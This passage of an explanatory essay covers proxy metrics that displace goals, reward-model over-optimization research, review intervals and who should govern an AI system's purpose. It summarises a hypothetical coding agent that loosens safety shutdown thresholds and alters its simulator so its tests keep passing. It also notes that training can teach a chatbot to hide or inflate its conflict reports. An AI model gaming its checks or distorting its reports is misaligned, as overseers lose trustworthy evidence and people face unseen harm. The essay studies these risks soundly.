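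The alternatives to the original design all have drawbacks. METR could assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. It would then no longer withhold AI from individual tasks, but it would drive away even more of the people who refuse to work without it. METR could set the tasks itself, which would make them somewhat less realistic. It could also run shorter trials at higher pay, or observe ordinary work without a comparison group. Epoch AI used observation of this kind to make an estimate from code that engineers had written with AI, and cautioned that the estimate fell short of causal evidence. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something else.

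The same decay can affect a holdout group. As the new version of a chatbot improves, people stuck on the old one will find a way to switch or will stop using it, leaving those who care least about the difference. A company should record who refuses to join a comparison and who leaves it, as METR did, and review the method if either number rises.

### Signs of displacement

Displacement depends on what people decide when the proxy and the goal conflict, so a disappointing outcome alone is not displacement. Four practical signs suggest it: the proxy and the outcomes diverge, people excuse contrary evidence, staff can't state the goal without the metric, and exceptions always favor the metric. These are rules of thumb, and an organization can show one of them for innocent reasons.

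Divergence is the easiest to measure. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 programmers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. AI agents that worked alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741 percent, but software releases by only 20 percent. The researchers blamed human bottlenecks, and an executive interviewed by IT Brew said that testing and review hold up production. This divergence would become displacement if a company knew about it and kept rewarding its programmers for lines of code.

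People can always find something wrong with unwelcome evidence, and sometimes they are right. When METR set aside the results of its own second trial, it explained which way the bias ran, asked participants how often they had withheld tasks, and published data that an outsider could reanalyze, which makes the decision look less like an excuse. One check is to ask whether the same people would have raised the same objection to a favorable result. If OpenAI's testers had loved HH, probably no one would have dismissed their view as subjective.

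One way to check for the third sign is to ask the people who run a system what it is for, without letting them mention the metric. A member of the parcel chatbot's team might answer that customers should get their parcels or their money back. If the team can only offer variations on "better ratings", it may have lost sight of the goal. OpenAI's spokesperson would pass this test, since she told the Times that ChatGPT should help users thrive and reach their goals, and mentioned return visits as evidence of usefulness. But passing is weak reassurance, because a practiced spokesperson can state a goal that has no influence on decisions.

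Exceptions to the proxy are harder to fake, so a company can log every decision in which the proxy conflicted with other evidence. Following the proxy will often be right, because hunches and complaints can mislead. But if the other evidence should prevail in a third of these decisions, the chance that the proxy should prevail in eight in a row is only about 4 percent, so a run like that needs an explanation. OpenAI's record in April 2025 is too short for this kind of count, and it is mixed. The company launched HH against its testers' advice, then withdrew a version that had done well in its A/B tests. According to the Times, it then restored GG to keep measurable gains in mathematics and coding.

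## How hard to optimize a proxy and how often to review it

Signs of displacement appear only after decisions have begun to serve the proxy. An organization would rather know beforehand how hard it can optimize a proxy and how long a system can run before someone needs to compare the proxy with the goal again. Theory and experiments show how harm can grow with optimization and when regular correction prevents it, but they do not specify how many months to leave between reviews.

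### When an incomplete proxy does more harm than good

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The person's utility, a measure of how well off they are, rises with each of several attributes of the world. Listing every attribute is impractical, so the person gives the robot a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

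In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer builds the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four attributes.

The proxy gives no credit for resources left to an attribute that it omits. If the optimization settles down, every omitted attribute therefore ends at its lowest possible value. This may not matter much, since the person might care little about the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it does matter under two conditions:

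- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Fully optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy then leaves the person's utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough to bring utility that low. Choosing better attributes or a different optimization method does not prevent this. The first condition typically holds when each attribute adds less utility per unit of resources as its amount increases.

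### A case with two attributes

Suppose a clinic has 10 hours of nurses' time a day. A scheduling system divides it between *a* hours of appointments and *b* hours of follow-up calls, where a + b = 10. Utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only appointments.

| Appointments (the proxy) | Follow-up calls | Utility |
|---|---|---|
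| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

An extra hour of appointments changes utility at the rate 1/a − 1/(10 − a), which is positive below a = 5 and negative above it. Utility is back to its starting level at a = 8 and falls without limit as calls approach zero.

The example also shows why the second condition matters. If a contract guarantees at least three hours of calls, full optimization stops at a = 7, where the clinic is still better off than when it started. If the guarantee is less than two hours, full optimization leaves the clinic worse off.

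Now suppose the system moves half an hour a month from calls to appointments. Utility peaks in month 6 and returns to its starting level in month 12. An annual review would find that the clinic had gained nothing, after six months of decline. If the system moves v hours a month, the next review has to come within

(5 − a)/v months

to catch the peak. That is six months when a = 2 but only two months when a = 4, so an interval that was safe at the beginning becomes too long later. If the clinic is content to be no worse off than at its last review, it can wait twice as long.

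The clinic cannot tell from the proxy when it has reached the peak, because appointments rise by half an hour every month both before and after it. The same readings also fit very different peaks. If calls mattered four times as much, utility would be ln a + 4 ln b, which peaks at a = 2, and the clinic should never have begun. If the nurses had 20 hours to divide, the peak would be at a = 10. To tell these situations apart, somebody has to look at the calls or the patients' health.

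### What regular updating can guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals, each time seeing the state of the world and choosing to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the best result the person can guarantee is no gain, by switching the robot off immediately. If the robot runs, it might sacrifice a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny rise in the proxy.

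They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it puts everything it takes from omitted attributes into the proxy. In the clinic, every hour taken from calls has to become an hour of appointments. The person then builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. At a = 2, the sensitivity of appointments is 1/2 and that of calls is 1/8, so the proxy should count appointments.

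The paper proves that, for small enough changes, any efficient rise in such a proxy also raises utility. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay within that range until the next review, the person can get one improvement after another. At a = 5, both sensitivities are 1/5 and the guarantee ends. A clinic that started at a = 9 should pursue the same goal but count calls as its proxy instead.

The result guarantees improvement, but convergence to the best possible outcome requires the further assumption that the robot leaves every attribute outside the current proxy unchanged.

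To meet these conditions, an organization would need to do much more than schedule reviews. At each review it would have to see everything that matters, including whatever the proxy omits, and know how much each part matters. What it wants would have to stay the same throughout. The system would have to be efficient, slow relative to the reviews, and unable to obstruct a change of proxy. In practice, evidence about outcomes is late and incomplete, and systems can be inefficient. For example, an update to a chatbot can make its advice worse without raising its ratings.

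The published NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was favorable but included a concern about whether the results apply to current systems. The paper's theorem gives an organization a reason to review its proxy, but it is not evidence that a particular schedule is frequent enough.

### The over-optimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons.

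The experiments optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to write answers that the proxy scores higher.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they measured how far the result had moved from the initial policy. A policy, here, is the set of probabilities with which a system gives each possible answer. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

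KL = the average of ln(new probability / initial probability), over answers drawn from the new policy.

The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical, and the distance between them is d = √KL. For best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, Gao and colleagues calculated KL as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 answers therefore gives a KL of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4.

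The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. Roughly, α describes the gain from optimization, and β describes the damage from too much of it.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or choosing from about 147 answers, and the gain is 1. Choosing from 60,000 answers reduces the gain to about 0.66, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

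Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve in their setting. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0. Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance.

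The "true" reward in these curves is the score of a model. A peak marks the point where a smaller model's preferences stop being useful for predicting a larger model's. People might have started to dislike the answers much earlier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that different reward models may share errors. A developer should therefore not use their graphs to decide how far it is safe to optimize a proxy.

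*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers, so the standard of truth was again a model. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimization.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 confirms or corrects

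The early square-root rise has held up, and researchers now have a better account of how it depends on data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one in a simplified model: the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL that the developer allows. They tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results.

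This suggests that the optimization budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the natural logarithm from 9.2 to 11.5, so ten times as much feedback supports a budget only about 25 percent larger and a gain about 12 percent larger. The gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

A smaller correction is that, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the KL formula for best-of-n gives only an upper bound on the divergence, so the true divergence may be lower than Gao and colleagues calculated.

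Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used them to train story-writing models. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing model trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating.

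In one case, training a reasoning judge raised its accuracy on the fixed stories from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. The rating of the writer trained with it rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a writer using the untrained judge was rated 542, so the more accurate judge was worth using only if someone stopped the writer's training in time.

The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The gold evaluator was another model, which agreed with 79 percent of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and a limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Despite these uncertainties, a developer should review what the system does now, even if the proxy was accurate on last year's data.

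In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes this objective will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what is wanted. They imagine a coding agent rewarded for reducing power outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that it keeps passing the tests, which creates a risk of a huge blackout.

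The simplest form of the proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. An extended version allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between groups. Whether to accept the conclusion therefore depends largely on how much one thinks real systems can generalize.

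### Five ways to limit over-optimization

**Stopping early** works if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. The gold score showed the peak in the experiments, but a real developer needs outcome evidence during training. If that evidence arrives after the peak, the developer has to return to an earlier version. Stopping training also doesn't prevent over-optimization later, when a system generates several answers and uses a proxy to choose among them.

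**Limiting departure from a trusted policy** assumes that the old policy was acceptable and that harm grows with distance from it. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence, a measure of this distance, acted much like early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n, so a limit set for one method cannot be transferred to the other. Even under a tight limit, a small, targeted change can greatly alter behavior.

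*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a better way to use a KL budget. The method chooses from a random number of answers and comes very close to the best proxy score possible for a given KL, but it does not determine how large the budget should be. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive limit on information about the designer's wishes, some proxy at some level of optimization pressure does better than a system that has learned nothing. The proof does not identify that level or cover every proxy.

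**Using several proxies with thresholds** prevents success on one requirement from offsetting failure on another. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. If engineers score the car only on how well it imitates human drivers, better predictions on ordinary roads can hide worse responses to rare hazards. With thresholds, imitation beyond an acceptable level does not raise the score, and the car must still pass a separate test on hazards.

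They would also test the system on requirements that were not used in training. Their simplest method is guaranteed to estimate the gap between old and new requirements to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 percent confidence, if it is given 3,506 new requirements and ten examples of each. Few organizations could write that many independent requirements. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of requirement that somebody thought to include. If the clinic sets minimum hours for calls but forgets staff training, the system can take the time from training.

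**Keeping uncertainty about the objective** means treating the proxy as one guess among several. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention earlier work arguing that some uncertainty should always remain, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. Suppose the scheduling system has two guesses, that calls matter as much as appointments or that they matter four times as much. At a = 2, the guesses give different answers about whether to add appointments, so the system can ask. This fails if both guesses leave out calls, because both then lead to the same mistake. A system that asks about everything is not much use either.

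**Scheduled review** can correct an omission that nobody foresaw, which the other controls mostly cannot. It requires a reviewer who sees evidence from outside the proxy and can act on it. It fails if serious, irreversible harm happens between reviews, so it works best with a limit on how far the system can move in that time. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continually updating the objective would be enough to avert catastrophe.

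### A rule for the review interval

The clinic's formula assumed that a review uses up-to-date information and takes effect at once. In practice, the evidence describes the past and a correction takes time. Allowing for both gives

longest interval = margin / speed − delay in the evidence − time to make a change.

The margin is how much further the proxy can rise above its level in the latest evidence before the goal stops improving. The speed is how fast the proxy is rising.

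Suppose the parcel company judges that its chatbot's average rating can rise another 0.3 stars before the link with recovered parcels becomes doubtful. The rating rises by 0.05 stars a month, so it would reach that point in 6 months. Outcome records arrive a month late and retraining takes a month, so reviews can be at most 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 months apart. If a new training method makes the rating rise twice as fast, the longest interval shrinks to one month. If the rating rises three times as fast, the interval is zero and no review schedule is frequent enough, so the company would have to slow the training or get its evidence sooner.

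Developers can also schedule reviews by the amount of optimization instead of by the calendar. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new reward model on fresh feedback at each of k equal steps. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the final gain rises by βd ln k. Suppose the effort of training each new reward model counts as a loss of c from the gain. The best number of steps is then βd/c, so each step covers a distance of c/β regardless of the run's total length. A developer that covers this distance in half the time should therefore collect fresh feedback twice as often. Gao and colleagues did not test their calculation, and they expect it to fail for very short steps.

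A practical rule is to shorten the interval when optimization pressure, system capability or change in use increases. The support for its parts varies:

| Part of the rule | Support |
|---|---|
| A fixed, incomplete proxy eventually does harm | Proved under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two conditions |
| Frequent enough updating brings improvement | Proved for an efficient, slow-moving system whose whole state the person can see |
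| Faster optimization requires shorter intervals | Follows from the model if the margin stays the same |
| More capable systems require shorter intervals | Judgment |
| Changes in use require an earlier review | Judgment, although the clinic shows how it can happen |
| The size of the margin | Judgment, informed by outcome evidence |

The evidence on capability is mixed. Gao and colleagues expected larger language models to over-optimize sooner, but the two sizes they compared peaked at almost the same distance. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but concede that neither has an agreed measure, so no one can calculate how much a more capable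 model should shorten the interval between reviews. Reviewing soon after each major model change is still sensible, because the new model may be able to raise the proxy in ways that the old one, on which the margin was based, could not.

A change in how the system is used can move the peak even if the system itself doesn't change. If the clinic begins to treat frailer patients and calls become twice as important, the peak moves from a = 5 to about 3.3. A clinic at a = 4 would then be past the peak, with no change in the proxy. Other changes would move the peak the other way, but the clinic cannot know which has happened until it checks. The parcel company should hold a review when it starts to carry medicines, even if the last one was a month ago.

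## Who should hold the right to revise the purpose

A review accomplishes little unless somebody has the authority to act on it. The parcel company wrote its declaration before it carried medicines, so the declaration doesn't cover how long other customers may wait so that medicines arrive sooner. If nobody has the authority to decide this, the chatbot will handle these cases in whatever way earns the higher star rating.

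### Gaps that no declaration can close

Economists have studied this problem in contracts, which are incomplete because nobody can foresee every event that might matter to a long agreement. In work that began in the 1980s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore called the power to decide what a contract doesn't cover "residual control rights", and treated it as the essence of owning something. A firm that leases a machine may use it as the lease allows, but the owner decides everything the lease leaves open.

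These rights affect what people do long before a gap appears. Suppose a hospital could spend $60,000 on outcome evidence, and revising its patient-selection algorithm's purpose in light of that evidence would make the algorithm worth $100,000 more. If the hospital holds the right to revise, it gains $40,000 overall, so it will collect the evidence. If the developer holds the right, the hospital has to bargain for the change after spending the money. An even split of the $100,000 would return only $50,000 of the $60,000 it spent, so it won't collect the evidence.

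The developer has the same problem if the hospital holds the right. It could spend $30,000 to make the algorithm easier to retrain, which would create $50,000 of value, but it would keep only $25,000 of that, so it would not invest. Hospital control therefore produces a net gain of $40,000, and developer control $20,000. In general, the right should go to the party whose contributions matter most and are hardest to specify in advance.

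That argument covers only the parties who bargain. The patients the algorithm ranks have no contract with the developer, and their losses don't appear in either sum.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, apply the theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. They compare the objective a developer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. They mainly argue that contracts between people work because culture and law supply terms that nobody wrote down. A new clerk told to close parcel complaints quickly knows he isn't allowed to lie to do it, but a chatbot trained to close complaints may lack that restraint. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can connect an instruction with these unwritten rules, as people do.

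Success would leave fewer gaps for people to fill, but some gaps have no right answer for a system to find. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) separates normative uncertainty, which a system can reduce by learning more about its environment, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no prior standard or consensus. Data can resolve uncertainty about whether customers prefer to hear about delays by text or email. But how long a customer should wait for shoes so that someone else's medicine arrives sooner is indeterminate until somebody decides. Dobbe and his co-authors argue that mathematics alone cannot settle such questions, and that developers need channels for the people concerned to shape the criteria.

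### Six powers that need not go together

"The right to revise" sounds like a single power, but an organization can divide the work of revision into six.

| Power | Example at the parcel company | Suitable holders |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger a review | A clerk reports a run of broken refund promises | Many people, including staff and customers |
| Suspend the system | A manager switches off the chatbot and sends customers to human staff | A few people, at least one of them always on duty |
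| Propose a change | Someone drafts a purpose that gives medicines priority | Anyone willing to do the work |
| Decide on the change | A named body adopts or rejects the draft | One body that has to answer for the result |
| Veto the change | A patients' representative blocks a draft that removes a safety limit | Very few parties, on stated grounds |
| Appeal against the decision | A customer asks for a second hearing | Anyone the decision harms, before people who did not make it |

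One reason to give these powers to different people is that mistakes in using them differ in cost. If a fault would cost $200,000 and a review that catches it costs $5,000, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 2.5 percent. If suspending the chatbot costs $50,000 in lost service, the chance of a fault has to exceed 25 percent for the suspension to be worthwhile. The company can therefore let hundreds of people call for a review on suspicion alone, but should let only a few suspend the chatbot.

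Conflicts of interest are another reason to separate proposing a revision from approving it. A manager who has missed her ratings target may know better than anyone that the rating is a poor measure, but she also benefits from replacing it. She should be able to propose a new measure, and somebody else should decide whether to adopt it. OpenAI had the reverse problem when its expert testers could raise concerns about the sycophantic update but did not decide whether to launch it.

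Vetoes need the most care because each added veto makes a good change less likely to pass. If five parties can each block a change, and each would independently approve a good one 80 percent of the time, a good change passes only about a third of the time. Limiting each veto to particular grounds, such as the breach of a safety limit, protects what matters without letting each party block a change for any reason.

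### Comparing the candidates

Statutes and company rules already assign some of these powers, but they don't settle who should have them. The entries below are judgments about typical cases, and a particular hospital or regulator may be much better or worse than the typical one described in its row.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Exposure to harm | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
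| Developer | Training and test results; little about local effects | Sales and reputation | Low | High | Weak beyond its own customers |
| Deployer | Local use and outcomes | Good service, but also lower costs | Moderate | High | Fair, since it answers for the service |
| Users | Their own experience | Their own benefit | High | Quick to leave, slow to organize | Strong for themselves, weak for others |
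| Affected people | Harms that nobody else records | Avoiding those harms | Highest | Low | Strong, if someone can fairly represent them |
| Independent board | What staff and experts tell it | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Low | Moderate | Depends on its mandate |
| Regulators and legislatures | Broad but rarely detailed | Public duty and political pressure | Low | Low | Strongest, in a democracy |

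**Developers** can see exactly what training rewarded, and they are often the only ones who can retrain the model. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, probably faster than an outside body could have acted. But OpenAI had also chosen the reward signals that helped cause the problem. And a developer that sells one model to hundreds of organizations cannot know what each one needs. Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them propose changes and suspend a faulty system, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what the system is for.

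**Deployers** see the results and have to explain them to the people they serve. In the health-care case, the hospital had both the algorithm's scores and the medical records that contradicted them. But a deployer can profit when the proxy displaces the goal. A hospital under financial pressure may favor an algorithm that finds expensive patients, even if sicker ones lose their places.

**Users** know whether a system makes their own lives easier, and a company that ignores them will lose them. They can have influence without a formal right, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then brought it back. But users in A/B tests seemed to like the sycophantic update, and a customer who is happy with a quick delivery can't speak for the neighbor who keeps receiving the wrong parcels.

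**Affected people** have the best claim on grounds of fairness, since they bear harms they did not choose. They also notice things that dashboards don't record. But they rarely share a single view. An algorithm that ranks tenants for housing affects both those who gain a place on the list and those who lose one, so giving affected people a decisive vote only moves the disagreement into that group. It is more workable to give them seats on the deciding body, along with strong rights to appeal and to trigger reviews.

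Members of an **independent board** have no bonuses tied to the proxy and can take the time to understand a system, but the board still relies on the organization for information and often for money. Good intentions would not be enough either. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes a true altruist who runs an AI system according to society's preferences. If the altruist misjudges those preferences, or they change, the altruist becomes a dictator, and the risk is serious wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake.

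**Regulators and legislatures** can bind every competitor at once, which matters when a company that adopts a stricter purpose would lose business to one that doesn't. Voters can also remove legislators. But a legislature can't keep up with monthly changes to a parcel chatbot, and detailed rules may be out of date before they take effect. It is better at setting limits and making sure somebody hears appeals.

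For an ordinary commercial system, the deployer seems the best party to revise the purpose, within limits that public bodies set. The case for giving that right to someone else gets stronger as more of the harm falls on people who cannot leave the system.

### Operators, society and the people who never agreed

Korinek and Balwit make that point more precise by separating two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

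In one example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed by this, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns about the polarization and changes nothing, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

Users see the same feed in both versions, but the remedies differ. The dismayed Mark only needed better evidence, and he will use his right to revise the purpose. The other Mark already has the evidence, so further audits will achieve little unless someone else can overrule him.

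Giving the decision to society is hard because people disagree. Korinek and Balwit suggest using a partial ordering, which includes only comparisons that people broadly agree on. For example, people may agree that option A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Under this approach, a system must respect the agreed comparisons. Where people disagree, society may leave operators free to choose or may need a procedure for resolving the conflict.

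Voting does not always provide one. Korinek and Balwit cite Condorcet's discovery, published in 1785, that majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose three people have to choose a rule for allocating donated kidneys:

- Ana ranks "most years of life gained" first, then "longest wait", then a lottery.
- Ben ranks "longest wait" first, then a lottery, then "most years gained".
- Cleo ranks a lottery first, then "most years gained", then "longest wait".

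Years gained beats waiting, waiting beats the lottery, and the lottery beats years gained, each by two votes to one. If the group first compares years gained with waiting and then compares the winner with the lottery, the lottery wins. If it first compares waiting with the lottery and then compares the winner with years gained, years gained wins. Whoever controls the order of proposals can therefore control the outcome, even though all three members have an equal vote.

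Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, would give this power to each individual. They argue that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them. Before using a system, its operator would publish an alignment statement covering its purpose, data, risks and expected effects. An approval statement would then record who agreed, for how long, and what happens if the system behaves differently. People could complain if a system affected them without their approval or in a way they had not approved. People who never use the system would also have these rights.

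In their example, a teacher wants a language model to write quizzes and help grade essays. The students' parents and the school's administrators could approve it for one school year, on conditions such as a ban on humanlike language. If some parents objected, the school could do without the model or add a second one from another provider.

This works reasonably well in a classroom, because there are few people to ask and the school has alternatives. It fails when one rule must cover everybody. A kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another, so every allocation rule affects everyone on the list. Every rule, including the current one, would give someone reason to reject it. Hodel and Kotut also suggest an approval score, the share of affected people who approve. Among 100,000 patients, a score of 90 percent would still leave 10,000 under a rule they had not approved.

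Hodel and Kotut concede that their ideal is infeasible in practice, and offer it as a contrast to the equally unrealistic idea that one system can suit everyone. An organization can still follow parts of the ideal without universal consent by stating the purpose before asking for approval, letting the approval expire, and hearing complaints from people who are not its customers.

### Should an AI system be able to report a conflict?

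The candidates so far are all people or organizations, but an AI system may be well placed to notice that its metric conflicts with its purpose. The parcel chatbot handles every conversation, whereas auditors read a few hundred. It could flag a customer who gave five stars on Monday but came back on Friday because the parcel never arrived.

It makes sense to let an AI system report that its metric has displaced its goal, but not to let it change the metric or the purpose. It might choose a metric that is easy to satisfy, or it could revise its purpose so that almost any behavior counts as success. Reporting leaves both decisions with people and gives them evidence they might otherwise miss.

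A report is still an output of the system, so training can distort it. If flagged conversations count against the chatbot's score, training will teach it not to flag them. If flags tend to lead to an easier metric, training may teach it to flag too much. The company should keep these reports out of the reward and send them to someone whose pay does not depend on the rating. It also should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that all is well.

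The volume of reports is a more mundane difficulty. Suppose a million conversations include 100 real conflicts. The chatbot reports 80 of them, but also raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other conversations. The company then receives about 1,080 reports, and only about 7 percent are correct. Reviewers could check a random sample and look for patterns, but the company would be unwise to let each report start a formal review. Automatic suspension would be worse, because the system's power to report would then also give it the power to suspend.

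### How Americans rewrote the rules for donated kidneys

People have argued over the purpose of the algorithm that allocates kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, and the record of that argument is unusually full. When a kidney becomes available, the algorithm ranks the possible recipients. It applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data, but the choice behind it is similar to those behind many AI systems. According to NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved*, about 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and only about a fifth of those in need get one in a typical year.

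David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern such software, tells the story in his book *Voices in the Code*. He also told it in a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, and in a panel discussion. Hendrix (2023) published the panel's transcript, which is also called *Voices in the Code*.

The idea that doctors should not make these choices alone goes back to the early 1960s. Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, had made long-term dialysis possible but had only four machines. Doctors identified the patients who could benefit, and a committee of laypeople chose among them. The committee had no clear rules, and it seems to have favored men with jobs and families. It closed after a public backlash. Its members' good faith did not make up for the lack of a declared purpose to guide their decisions.

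Today a national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, sets the rules. Its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the seats on its board for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. A separate nonprofit, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulates proposed rules and publishes data on how the existing ones work.

By 2003, the old rules were plainly wasting organs. Older patients sometimes received kidneys that could have lasted for decades, while young patients received worn ones and later needed another transplant. The first serious proposal was to rank patients by

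years gained = expected years of life with a transplant − expected years on dialysis.

In a made-up example, a 25-year-old who could expect to live 40 years with a transplant and 15 without one would gain 25 years. She would rank ahead of a 60-year-old who could expect 12 years with a transplant and 5 without, a gain of 7. Many doctors liked this rule because it valued a year of life equally for everyone.

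In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors met in Dallas to discuss the proposal. The registry had projected, using simulations, that the proposal would raise the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties from 7 to 23 percent and cut the share going to people in their fifties by roughly half.

Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, argued that he would lose his place under the proposed rule because he had not needed a kidney when he was younger. He had looked after himself for decades and run marathons, which had helped delay his kidney failure. His daughters had inherited the disease and could expect the rule to affect them in the same way.

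Other patients and advocates objected. The rule would also have favored people who were otherwise healthy, who tended to be richer and to have had better medical care. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that maximizing total benefit would have punished people for their past lack of care. Kidney failure is three to four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly for such reasons. The network dropped the proposal.

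Its next plan would have given the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest and matched the rest by age. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that donor and recipient could be no more than 15 years apart. Everyone would have kept roughly the same chance of a kidney, but the government objected that matching by age violated the Age Discrimination Act.

The compromise took effect on December 4, 2014. It kept the special treatment of the best kidneys but allocated the rest mostly by waiting time. Waiting time had previously started when a doctor put a patient on the list, which favored people who saw specialists early. Under the compromise, it could start when the patient began to need dialysis, even if they weren't listed until years later.

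A simulation in *New national allocation policy for deceased donor kidneys in the United States* projected that the median life of a transplanted kidney would rise modestly, from 8.82 to 9.07 years. Transplants would fall by 4.1 percent for patients aged 50 to 64 and by 2.7 percent for older ones, far less than under the proposal that Grawe had opposed. The simulation also projected minimal effects by race, but Robinson reports that the racial gap in listed patients' chances of a transplant narrowed greatly after the change. This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the cause, though the new starting point for waiting time is a plausible one.

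### What participation changed, and what it left alone

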